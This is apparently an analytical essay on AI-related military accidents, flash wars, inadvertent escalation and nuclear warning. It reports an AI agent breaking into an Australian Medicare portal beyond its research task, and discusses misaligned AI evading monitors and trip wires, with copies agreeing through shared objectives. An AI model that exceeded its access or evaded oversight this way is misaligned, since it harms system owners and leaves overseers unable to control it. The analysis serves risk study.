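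### Ding's study of software and military accidents

*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a safety engineering paper that draws heavily on aerospace cases, calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that both theories concentrate on what happens once a military is using a system, by which time contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that matter for safety.

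He blames the waterfall model of software development, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and the eventual users try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Perrow's theory fits this case badly because experts understood the fault, and a better-disciplined crew would not obviously have helped.

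Ding then works through four main cases.

In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s, but his supervisor maintained that the Navy had never asked for one. Another explanation is closer to Perrow's theory. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a Navy plane landing elsewhere, leading the crew to ask about the wrong aircraft. Ding replies that a simple alert could have told them the track number had changed.

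Patriot batteries shot down an F/A-18 and a Tornado in 2003. The false missile track before the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory well, because it came from an interaction that developers would have struggled to foresee. The Tornado shootdown fits much less well, because testers had already found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

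In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen controls confused the crew about which station was steering. The captain was used to running the system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions, and that mode removed built-in safeguards. This workaround made an accident more likely, although high-reliability theorists usually praise experienced operators who work around procedures.

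Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, had developed a flight-planning tool through repeated trials with its users. When the 2021 Kabul airlift overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours, and the operation flew out more than 120,000 people.

The Patriot case is the most persuasive because it separates a fault nobody had foreseen from one that people knew about and neglected. The airlift is weaker support because it involved scheduling software rather than weapons, and a single success cannot show that the development method made the difference. All four cases are also American. After almost any accident, investigators can find someone who gave a warning, but nobody counts the warnings that no accident followed. Ding partly answers this objection by citing a government report that criticised the testing of Aegis and was based on interviews completed months before the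 Vincennes fired.

If Ding is right, many military accidents are not inevitable, and armed forces could prevent a good number of them by involving crews earlier. That may be harder with AI systems bought from commercial developers. Ding warns that adapting off-the-shelf software to operators' needs can be prohibitively expensive.

### Faulty parts and parts that resist correction

Perrow's theory shows how people can lose control of a machine without anyone wanting them to. The operators at Three Mile Island could not correct the plant for more than two hours, though nothing in it was pursuing a goal. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever have goals of their own therefore still has a reason to fear loss of control. (Scharre uses a similar phrase more broadly. For him, any failure to behave as the operator intended is a "loss of effective control", even if the operator can put it right.)

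Normal-accident theory assumes that the parts of a system are not working against the people who run it. Scharre argues that war breaks this assumption because a military system has an enemy who looks for its weaknesses, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. The hypothetical fleet erred on 1 day in 1,000, but an enemy who discovered what triggers the error could cause it on a day of their choosing.

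A misaligned AI system would oppose its operators from within. Operators can deal with a stuck valve by finding it and closing it off, but an AI system that pursues an unintended objective may find another way to reach it. Adding slack, the obvious remedy for tight coupling, would give such a system more time as well as its operators. Independent checks also become harder to arrange. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check on the first, because the two might agree due to a shared objective even if both perceive the situation perfectly.

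These writers came close to the problem but did not pursue it. UNIDIR repeats the list of dangers from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but its example of reward hacking, software that learns to recognise tanks by the weather in the photographs, is an error of perception. It also mentions, in half a sentence, machines that pursue "emergent yet inexplicable goals". Scharre deals with artificial general intelligence in a footnote, where he grants that it could pose more serious challenges and refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

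Alignment researchers often propose surrounding an untrusted model with monitors and trip wires. Amodei and colleagues feared that a capable agent would notice a trip wire and avoid it. Perrow's followers add a useful concern about the trip wire itself. Maas fears that it will fail without anyone noticing, or react in a way nobody planned, and make the whole system harder to understand. A company that adds another monitor to a model it does not trust has to worry about both problems.

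## Automated forces reacting to each other too fast for humans

Perrow studied industrial plants and ships, each run by a single organisation that can at least redesign it. Two rival forces may also form a complex, tightly coupled system if their machines respond to each other, but nobody designed that system and each side can inspect only its own half. The feared result is a flash war, which would spread too fast for people to stop. The name comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a collapse in American share prices that lasted only minutes.

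### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on May 6, 2010, because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and investors often sell them to protect against a fall in the shares they own. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of two US financial regulators released that September, the program's only rule was to keep its sales at about 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

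The rule would make the program sell slowly in a quiet market, but heavy trading does not always mean that there are plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling as well, largely to one another. In 14 seconds near the bottom of the crash, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The sell program counted this back-and-forth trading as volume, so it sold faster.

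Too few investors wanted to keep the contracts the program was selling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, sellers who wanted to reduce their positions sold about 80,000 contracts net, while buyers who wanted to hold them bought only about 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the regulators' findings.

The E-Mini lost about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, then another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before it rebounded.

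The pause covered only one product on one exchange. According to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange switched shares of the consulting firm Accenture to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other venues that had not slowed down. Less than two minutes later, someone sold an Accenture share for one cent.

The same fund company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The comparison suggests that the speed of selling made a difference, although the market was also calmer during the earlier sale.

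### From flash crash to flash war

In their 2017 article, Altmann and Sauer used the crash to show that runaway interactions between algorithms already happen. They added a slower case from Amazon's marketplace in 2011, where the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million. One seller's program kept its price just below the other seller's, while the other's program kept its price about 27 percent above the first. The prices rose slowly enough for people to intervene, but nobody was watching, and weeks passed before one of the sellers stepped in.

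Opposing drone swarms would have a split second to evade or counter-attack at any sign of an attack, real or false. Altmann and Sauer argue that no military could test such an encounter beforehand, because the outcome would depend on the enemy's software as well as its own. They contrast this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when people had time to check again because bombers took hours to arrive and missiles took 10 to 30 minutes.

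Scharre brought the comparison to a wider audience in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he pointed out that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how the danger might grow. Warships have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s, because a crew may not have time to respond. Scharre imagines this small area of machine control spreading along an entire front, with thousands of drones on both sides. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, could then change the general instructions but not intervene in the action.

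Horowitz worries more about how the prospect of such speed would affect governments. He warned in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can let a country win faster but also lose faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he adds that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war very quickly may adopt riskier nuclear launch policies in advance. This danger exists as long as leaders believe a flash war could happen, even if one never does.

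These discussions also often use the terms "hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity." John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition, gave "hyperwar" its current meaning in 2017. According to the American Security Project, they defined it as conflict in which people are almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. "Battlefield singularity" is the point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) attributes the idea to some thinkers in China's armed forces and does not present it as official policy. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that most Chinese writers on the subject expect people to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, but to have only limited control over machines at the tactical level.

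Neither term implies that anyone has lost control of escalation. A hyperwar could in principle be brief and stay within the limits both governments wanted. A flash war also requires the machines' reactions to reinforce each other.

### A feedback model

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Two automated forces face each other, and each answers the other's last act after half a second. Its answer is *r* times as strong as what it received. If the first act has a strength of 1, then

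strength after *n* rounds = *r*ⁿ.

If *r* is 1.2, the strength first passes 100 after 26 rounds, or 13 seconds. If *r* is 0.9, the strength falls to 0.06 in the same time, and the combined strength of all the acts never exceeds ten times that of the first. The outcome depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and a military might not know its own *r*. A force that intends only to match each attack has an *r* of 1, but if its sensors overestimate every attack by 20 percent, its *r* will be 1.2.

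When the two sides follow different rules, the multiplier for a full cycle is the product of their individual multipliers. The Amazon booksellers had multipliers of roughly 0.998 and 1.27, so prices rose by a factor of about 1.27 each cycle, and the cautious seller did almost nothing to slow the rise. The table shows how other changes affect the military example.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Both sides answer at 1.2 | Passes 100 after 13 seconds |
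| Both answer at 0.9 | Dies away |
| One answers at 1.2, the other at 0.8 | Dies away slowly, by 4 percent per cycle |
| Both answer at 1.2, but one takes five minutes each time | Passes 100 after about 65 minutes |
| Both answer at 1.2, but one never exceeds a strength of 10 | Settles into alternating acts of 10 and 12 |
| Both answer at 1.2, with one five-second pause | Passes 100 after 18 seconds |

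With a delay, the escalation still passes 100 on the twenty-sixth round, but an hour is long enough for leaders to telephone each other. A cap on strength is more effective and works even if only one side adopts it. The fighting continues, though, and the side with the cap receives 12 for every 10 it deals out. A pause helps only if something changes before the machines resume, as when buyers returned to the E-Mini. If people used the pause at a strength of about 10 to reset both forces to 0.9, the strength would fall below 1 within 12 seconds of the restart.

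After a minute at 1.2, the model gives a strength of about three billion, but any real force would have run out of weapons long before then. The model also assumes that the two sides take turns. A fast force facing a slow one would probably keep firing, so a side that delayed alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Because it reduces war to a single quantity, the model cannot represent a threshold such as the first death.

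### RAND's wargame and its successors

That threshold turned out to be important in the best-known wargame on the subject, which Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if the parties made decisions at that speed.

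It did escalate, and the study attributes some of the inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. Wong told an interviewer in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only one another without anyone caring much. Instead the fighting killed people, and she said that "it was a different game after that." In the model's terms, a death could raise both the multiplier and the strength.

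Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to prove they can no longer swerve. If real governments behaved this way, they would remove the delay that human decisions add just when it was most needed. The RAND team also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

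The team concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. All these results come from an exploratory study. A game among human players can reveal a route to war that its designers had not thought of, but it cannot show how likely that route is or provide a realistic value for *r*.

Later games have used stronger designs or more recent technology. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis simulations in early 2023 as a randomised trial, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. Randomisation makes it possible to separate the effect of that knowledge from the quirks of a particular group. However, the experiment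 tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, which is closer to Horowitz's concern than to machines reacting to machines.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, helped develop a tabletop exercise that comes closer to the flash-war scenario. Breaking Defense reported that it put large American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft into a crisis in the South China Sea. Some of these vehicles were controlled by AI and others remotely by people. Remote control sharply limits what an operator can perceive even when the link works, so a slower human decision is not always better informed. Other researchers have language models play the governments, although League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models escalate.

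### How well the comparison fits

War has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading. Altmann and Sauer make this point, but they attribute the suspension of high-speed trading in the 2010 crash to circuit breakers established by monitoring authorities. The five-second pause actually came from a single exchange's own safeguard, and regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares only after the crash. Exchanges could also reverse some of the damage. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 percent away from the market price, including those at a cent. The military case is worse because nobody can undo a missile strike.

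Governments have some substitutes. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. States would share information about the automated systems they deploy, which could make surprises rarer and help diplomats after an incident, but diplomats could not convene in 13 seconds. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement to keep rival swarms from interacting, which would prevent the feedback more directly, but they doubt that any state capable of building swarms would accept the loss of military power.

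A limit that each military sets on its own machines may be easier to achieve, because no rival has to agree to it. A ship could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but a person would have to approve any attack on the vessel that launched them. Destroying a missile kills nobody on the other side, so it gives that side less reason to retaliate. The Patriot shootdowns showed that automatic defences can mistake an aircraft for a missile, but the rule would still require human approval for the attacks most likely to keep the feedback going.

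A second objection is that weapons take time to travel. A missile flying at one kilometre per second needs more than eight minutes to cover 500 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missiles to land before replying, 26 rounds would take more than three and a half hours. But if sensors detect the launch, software could order a reply within seconds, while the first missile is still in the air. Both sides would still eventually have to reload, move and refuel, which software cannot do in half a second.

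A true flash war is therefore probably limited to fights whose pace depends on decisions rather than weapons. Close-range fighting between swarms is one example, and cyberwarfare is a better one. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, summarises his view that logistics slow physical war while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A fast exchange between computer networks could still do damage that slower forces then respond to, so the effects might spread beyond those networks.

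Nobody has yet observed a flash war. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the world he describes may be several decades away. Most of the drones in Ukraine had remote pilots and did not work together, he said, and navies have rarely used the automatic modes of their defences in combat. Altmann and Sauer do not expect the feedback where only one side has autonomous weapons. Since the conditions for a flash war have hardly existed, the absence of one is weak evidence that they cannot happen. But for the same reason, those who predict flash wars have no measurements to support their prediction, and they cannot estimate *r* for a naval battle from the stock market.

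Much then depends on whether governments will create those conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives good reasons for restraint. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces want weapons that work reliably. But Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States would do if its competitors adopted machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. A cautious military might keep people involved for years, then remove them after losing its first battle to a faster opponent.

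### Systems that work as designed

None of this requires misalignment. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records from the E-Mini market, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days. Testing their programs one at a time would have shown normal behaviour. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement accompanying the regulators' findings, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton likewise wrote that there was "no one culprit".

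The fund company's program comes closest to being an exception. It followed a crude rule, and its users surely did not want to push down the price of what they were selling. Rudner and Toner might have called this a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. But people chose the rule, could read it, and could have switched the program off at any time.

Commanders in a flash war might be able to switch off their own machines, but the enemy's machines would still be firing, so each side would have a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Both governments could lose control of the war while still controlling their own AI systems. Better alignment would help only if the designers' intentions covered how a system should respond to another like it, including when to accept a loss without retaliating.

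## How an AI error can start a conflict neither side wanted

A war can start from an AI error without moving at machine speed. People can make every decision over hours or days and still end up in a conflict that neither government wanted, if one side acts on a falsehood and the other misreads the act. The chain runs as follows:

1. An AI system gives a false output, or does something nobody ordered.
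2. A commander relies on the output, or nobody stops the act in time.
3. The rival sees the result but cannot tell error from intent.
4. The rival responds as if the act had been deliberate.
5. Leaders on both sides cannot back down.

By the end of a crisis, leaders struggle to back down partly because retreating from a public threat hurts them politically at home. The political scientist James Fearon called this an audience cost. Still, leaders often find a way out. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. The American ambassador then sent a letter that said "very sorry" twice without accepting blame, which both governments found acceptable.

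The war happens only if every step occurs, so stopping any one of them prevents it. The invented numbers below illustrate how much the risk depends on circumstances.

| Step | Calm year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People fail to catch the error | 1 in 100, leaving 10 | 1 in 20, leaving 50 |
| The rival takes the act for deliberate | 1 in 2, leaving 5 | 4 in 5, leaving 40 |
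| The rival answers with force | 1 in 5, leaving 1 | 1 in 2, leaving 20 |
| Neither leader backs down | 1 in 20, leaving 0.05 | 1 in 4, leaving 5 |

The calm conditions produce one war every 20 years. The crisis conditions make war a hundred times as likely, although the AI is no worse and no single step becomes more than five times as likely. One week of crisis carries about as much risk as two calm years. Nobody knows the real values, but a good safety record in peacetime would be weak evidence about the risk of war in a crisis.

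### Posen's account and Johnson's revision

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic account of this kind of war in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He focused on how a conventional war could turn nuclear without either side planning it. He worried mainly that ordinary military operations would damage the other side's nuclear forces as a by-product.

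In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, where the Soviet Union kept many of the missile submarines it needed for retaliation. American commanders could regard this as sensible naval warfare, but Soviet leaders would have seen their second-strike capability shrink with each submarine lost, and might have felt pressure to use their missiles while they still had them.

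Posen named three causes: the security dilemma, the preference of military organisations for offensive plans, and the fog of war. Offensive plans tend to threaten more of what the enemy values. The fog of war is the confusion in which commanders misjudge what their own forces are doing as well as what the enemy intends.

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, revised this account for AI in "Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines" (2021). He keeps Posen's three causes and considers how AI might affect each. Conventional weapons with better AI could threaten nuclear forces that used to be safe, which would worsen the security dilemma. Armed forces that expect to gain from speed may favour striking early. Faster information processing may also add to the fog of war, because people have less time to question a system's output and may not understand how the system reached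 it.

The confusion Posen describes arises mostly among soldiers and governments. Johnson's main addition is the digital information environment, in which false stories and manipulated images reach leaders and the public during a crisis. A third party could plant the falsehood that starts the chain of events, and an angry public could then make it harder for leaders to back down. Johnson therefore expects technology to cause wars mainly through its political effects, and less through changes on the battlefield.

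This argument is theoretical, and Johnson had no example of AI setting off such a crisis. The closest case became public five years later and involved neither an attack on nuclear forces nor a disinformation campaign.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

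According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the military's usual format for intelligence, which made the error convincing. People decided how to respond to it.

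Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had used AI and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN credits the officials.

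The account rests on four anonymous sources, and no official has confirmed or denied it on the record. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

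One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is a guess about what China would have done. The plan was to board the ship, not to attack it, and an earlier dispute suggests that even a completed boarding might have led only to a diplomatic row. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and China was furious but did not retaliate with force.

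The comparison is only partly reassuring. China's navy was far weaker in 1993, and the inspectors boarded the Yinhe in port with China's consent. An armed boarding at sea during a war gives people more chances to start shooting.

If the boarding had gone ahead and provoked China, the escalation would have been inadvertent. Posen's fog of war was present in an unusual form. Commanders usually complain that they know too little, but this report gave them a specific, alarming claim in a format they had learned to trust. Automation bias may have made them more likely to accept it. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, a business school, in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

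People checked the report and nobody boarded the ship, so it is fair to say the system worked. But aircraft were already in the air when they checked, and it is unclear whether any rule required them to. CNN's sources described comparable earlier errors and said the military had no joint standard for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

### The Medicare breach

In the ship case, a person asked the AI a question and passed on its answer. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, can also start the chain of events by doing something nobody asked for.

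On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account, puts the number of government systems involved at four. The agent needed no private account or password because the server ran commands submitted through a public reporting page.

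OpenAI noticed the breach in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach happened, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read the email the next day. They took four more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and another week to ask OpenAI for details. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

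Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese complained about the delay in disclosure. OpenAI agreed that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It had wanted to finish investigating first, which is normal for a company but dangerous if the victim is an armed rival.

Australia is an ally of the United States. Suppose instead that the agent had got into a Chinese health ministry and that Chinese investigators had found the traces within a week. They would see a skilful intrusion that led back to an American company with Pentagon contracts. A patrol vessel that rams a pier has obviously malfunctioned, but nothing about this intrusion would look like a malfunction, because a competent spy would also look for a hidden way into a government server.

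China might then ask Washington for an explanation. American officials who knew nothing about it would honestly deny any involvement. When the company's email arrived in September, Chinese officials would learn that the denial was wrong and have to decide whether the Americans had been ignorant or lying. They would probably be less likely to believe the next denial, even if it was honest.

Even so, this hypothetical need not end in violence. Governments spy on one another constantly and rarely use force in reply, and health statistics are not important enough to start a war over. A public accusation or a retaliatory hack seems much more likely. The danger would be greater if the agent had entered an air-defence network or a power grid, and greater still if the two countries were already in a crisis.

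### Why a rival might not believe "it was the AI"

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its intelligence officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had got the location wrong. It apologised, paid compensation and punished some of those responsible. Many people in China still did not believe it was a mistake.

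A government that blames its software would face the same difficulty, because a guilty government would give the same excuse. Some more invented numbers show how little the excuse is worth. Suppose a rival's leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that an attack was an error. An innocent government would always say that the AI did it, and a guilty one would say so nine times in ten. After hearing the excuse, the leaders should believe in an error with probability

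0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

The statement has barely moved them. Now suppose the accused government also hands over complete logs and lets foreign engineers examine the system. If an innocent government would do this half the time and a guilty one could fake it one time in twenty, the probability rises to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71%.

Evidence that is hard to fake will do far more than a sincere telephone call to convince a rival that an attack was an error. But sharing it may be risky, because logs detailed enough to prove that a weapon misidentified a target would help the rival's engineers work out how to fool the weapon next time.

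People also blame AI for things it did not do. After the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Iran, many observers suspected AI, but the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. A rival that remembers such cases may suspect that a state blaming its AI is covering up somebody's negligence. In the ship case, that excuse would have been at best half true, because a person submitted the chatbot's answer as intelligence and other people launched the aircraft.

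### Hotlines, notification, markings and an incidents agreement

Analysts have proposed several confidence-building measures for this problem, most adapted from the Cold War. Hotlines are more useful here than in a flash war, because the chain of events usually leaves hours or days to talk. But they work only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, to his counterpart. The caller must also know what happened, and in the Chinese version of the Medicare breach, the only people who could explain it worked for a company without access to the hotline.

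A government can announce in advance where it will test autonomous craft, so that an unfamiliar vessel does not surprise other states, and it can promise to report serious accidents promptly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, states took only five months to agree on a convention that requires governments to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them. A similar rule for AI agents would also have to bind companies, and it would have to require notice by a deadline, even if the investigation is incomplete.

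Markings, such as a special light or radio signal, would let other crews know that a craft has nobody aboard. They could then understand why it ignores their calls and would know that sinking it kills no one. Knowing this can help restrain leaders. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of a drone. But the same knowledge may encourage people to attack or steal uncrewed craft. A government could also put false markings on a crewed ship and blame the software for the captain's actions.

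Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement would combine several of these ideas. It is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of their ships and aircraft harassing and sometimes hitting one another. The two navies agreed to stay out of each other's formations, to use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together, and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. After an incident they exchanged information through their naval attachés, and they met every year to review how well the rules worked. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons on either side, which probably made it easier to accept.

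A version for autonomous systems would set rules for how uncrewed craft behave near other countries' forces and give governments a regular channel for discussing what went wrong. The old rules rely heavily on a captain's judgement, for instance about what counts as a safe distance. Programmers would have to turn that judgement into exact distances and speeds. Engineers could then test in simulation whether the software obeys the rules, but a rival who learns that a drone always turns away at 500 metres could use that to herd it wherever he likes.

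Such an agreement seems worth having, but it would not have covered either of the 2026 cases. One began with a chatbot in an analyst's office and the other with a private company's agent on a computer network. The most useful remedies for the ship case were internal, such as labelling any claim from an AI system and confirming it with an independent source before sending aircraft.

### What governments have adopted

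Governments have adopted more of the old measures than the new ones. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2014 they agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air, written for crewed ships and planes. More than 50 countries have supported a declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, but it is not binding and China did not join. The autonomous incidents agreement is still a proposal.

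Before the 2026 talks, the most prominent AI commitment between the two governments was Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement on human judgement in nuclear launches. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, takes the statement as a sign of growing international consensus, but it would not apply to boarding a cargo ship.

China seems interested in going further. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that Chinese experts worry that AI could intensify escalation and weaken nuclear deterrence, even as China pursues capabilities similar to America's. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI, though nobody knew how it might work. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official and a researcher on *Dangerous Thresholds*, told the newspaper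 that China would not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but appeared more interested in AI. He thought the Chinese saw a gap in capability that might favour the United States. If that explains their interest, it could fade as the gap closes.

Trump said that he would discuss AI with Xi in Washington in late September, but by mid-August he had not explained what he wanted from the talks. CNN published its story about the ship six days before Xi was due to arrive. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese reaction published in the state-run Global Times, was mild and quoted no government official. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, said that the two countries could cooperate without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data, and should prioritize keeping technical failures from becoming security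 crises.

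## AI in nuclear warning, decision and launch

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to go back and read the report, but leaders who receive a warning of nuclear attack may have ten minutes to decide what to do. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond, and carry launch orders to the forces. AI could help or fail in each of these tasks. It could also raise the risk of nuclear war from outside NC3, by helping a rival find the submarines and missiles that a country relies on to retaliate.

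### The false alarm of September 1983

Early warning depends on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch and on radars that pick up the missile later in its flight. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko falsely showed American missiles heading for the Soviet Union, first one and then four more. Tensions were high after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

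Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack. That is possible, but they would still have had to make that decision, and Soviet ground radars never confirmed the launch. The false alarm is better evidence about how a person can catch a machine's error than about how close the world came to war. Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, an expectation that did not come from the satellite data.

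Oko did not use machine learning, which might do better at this task. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. But Agahi notes that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

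### What an alarm is worth

How far anyone should believe an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Consider an invented system that catches 99.9 percent of attacks and sounds falsely on 1 day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is *p*, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

0.999 × *p* / (0.999 × *p* + 0.0001 × (1 − *p*)).

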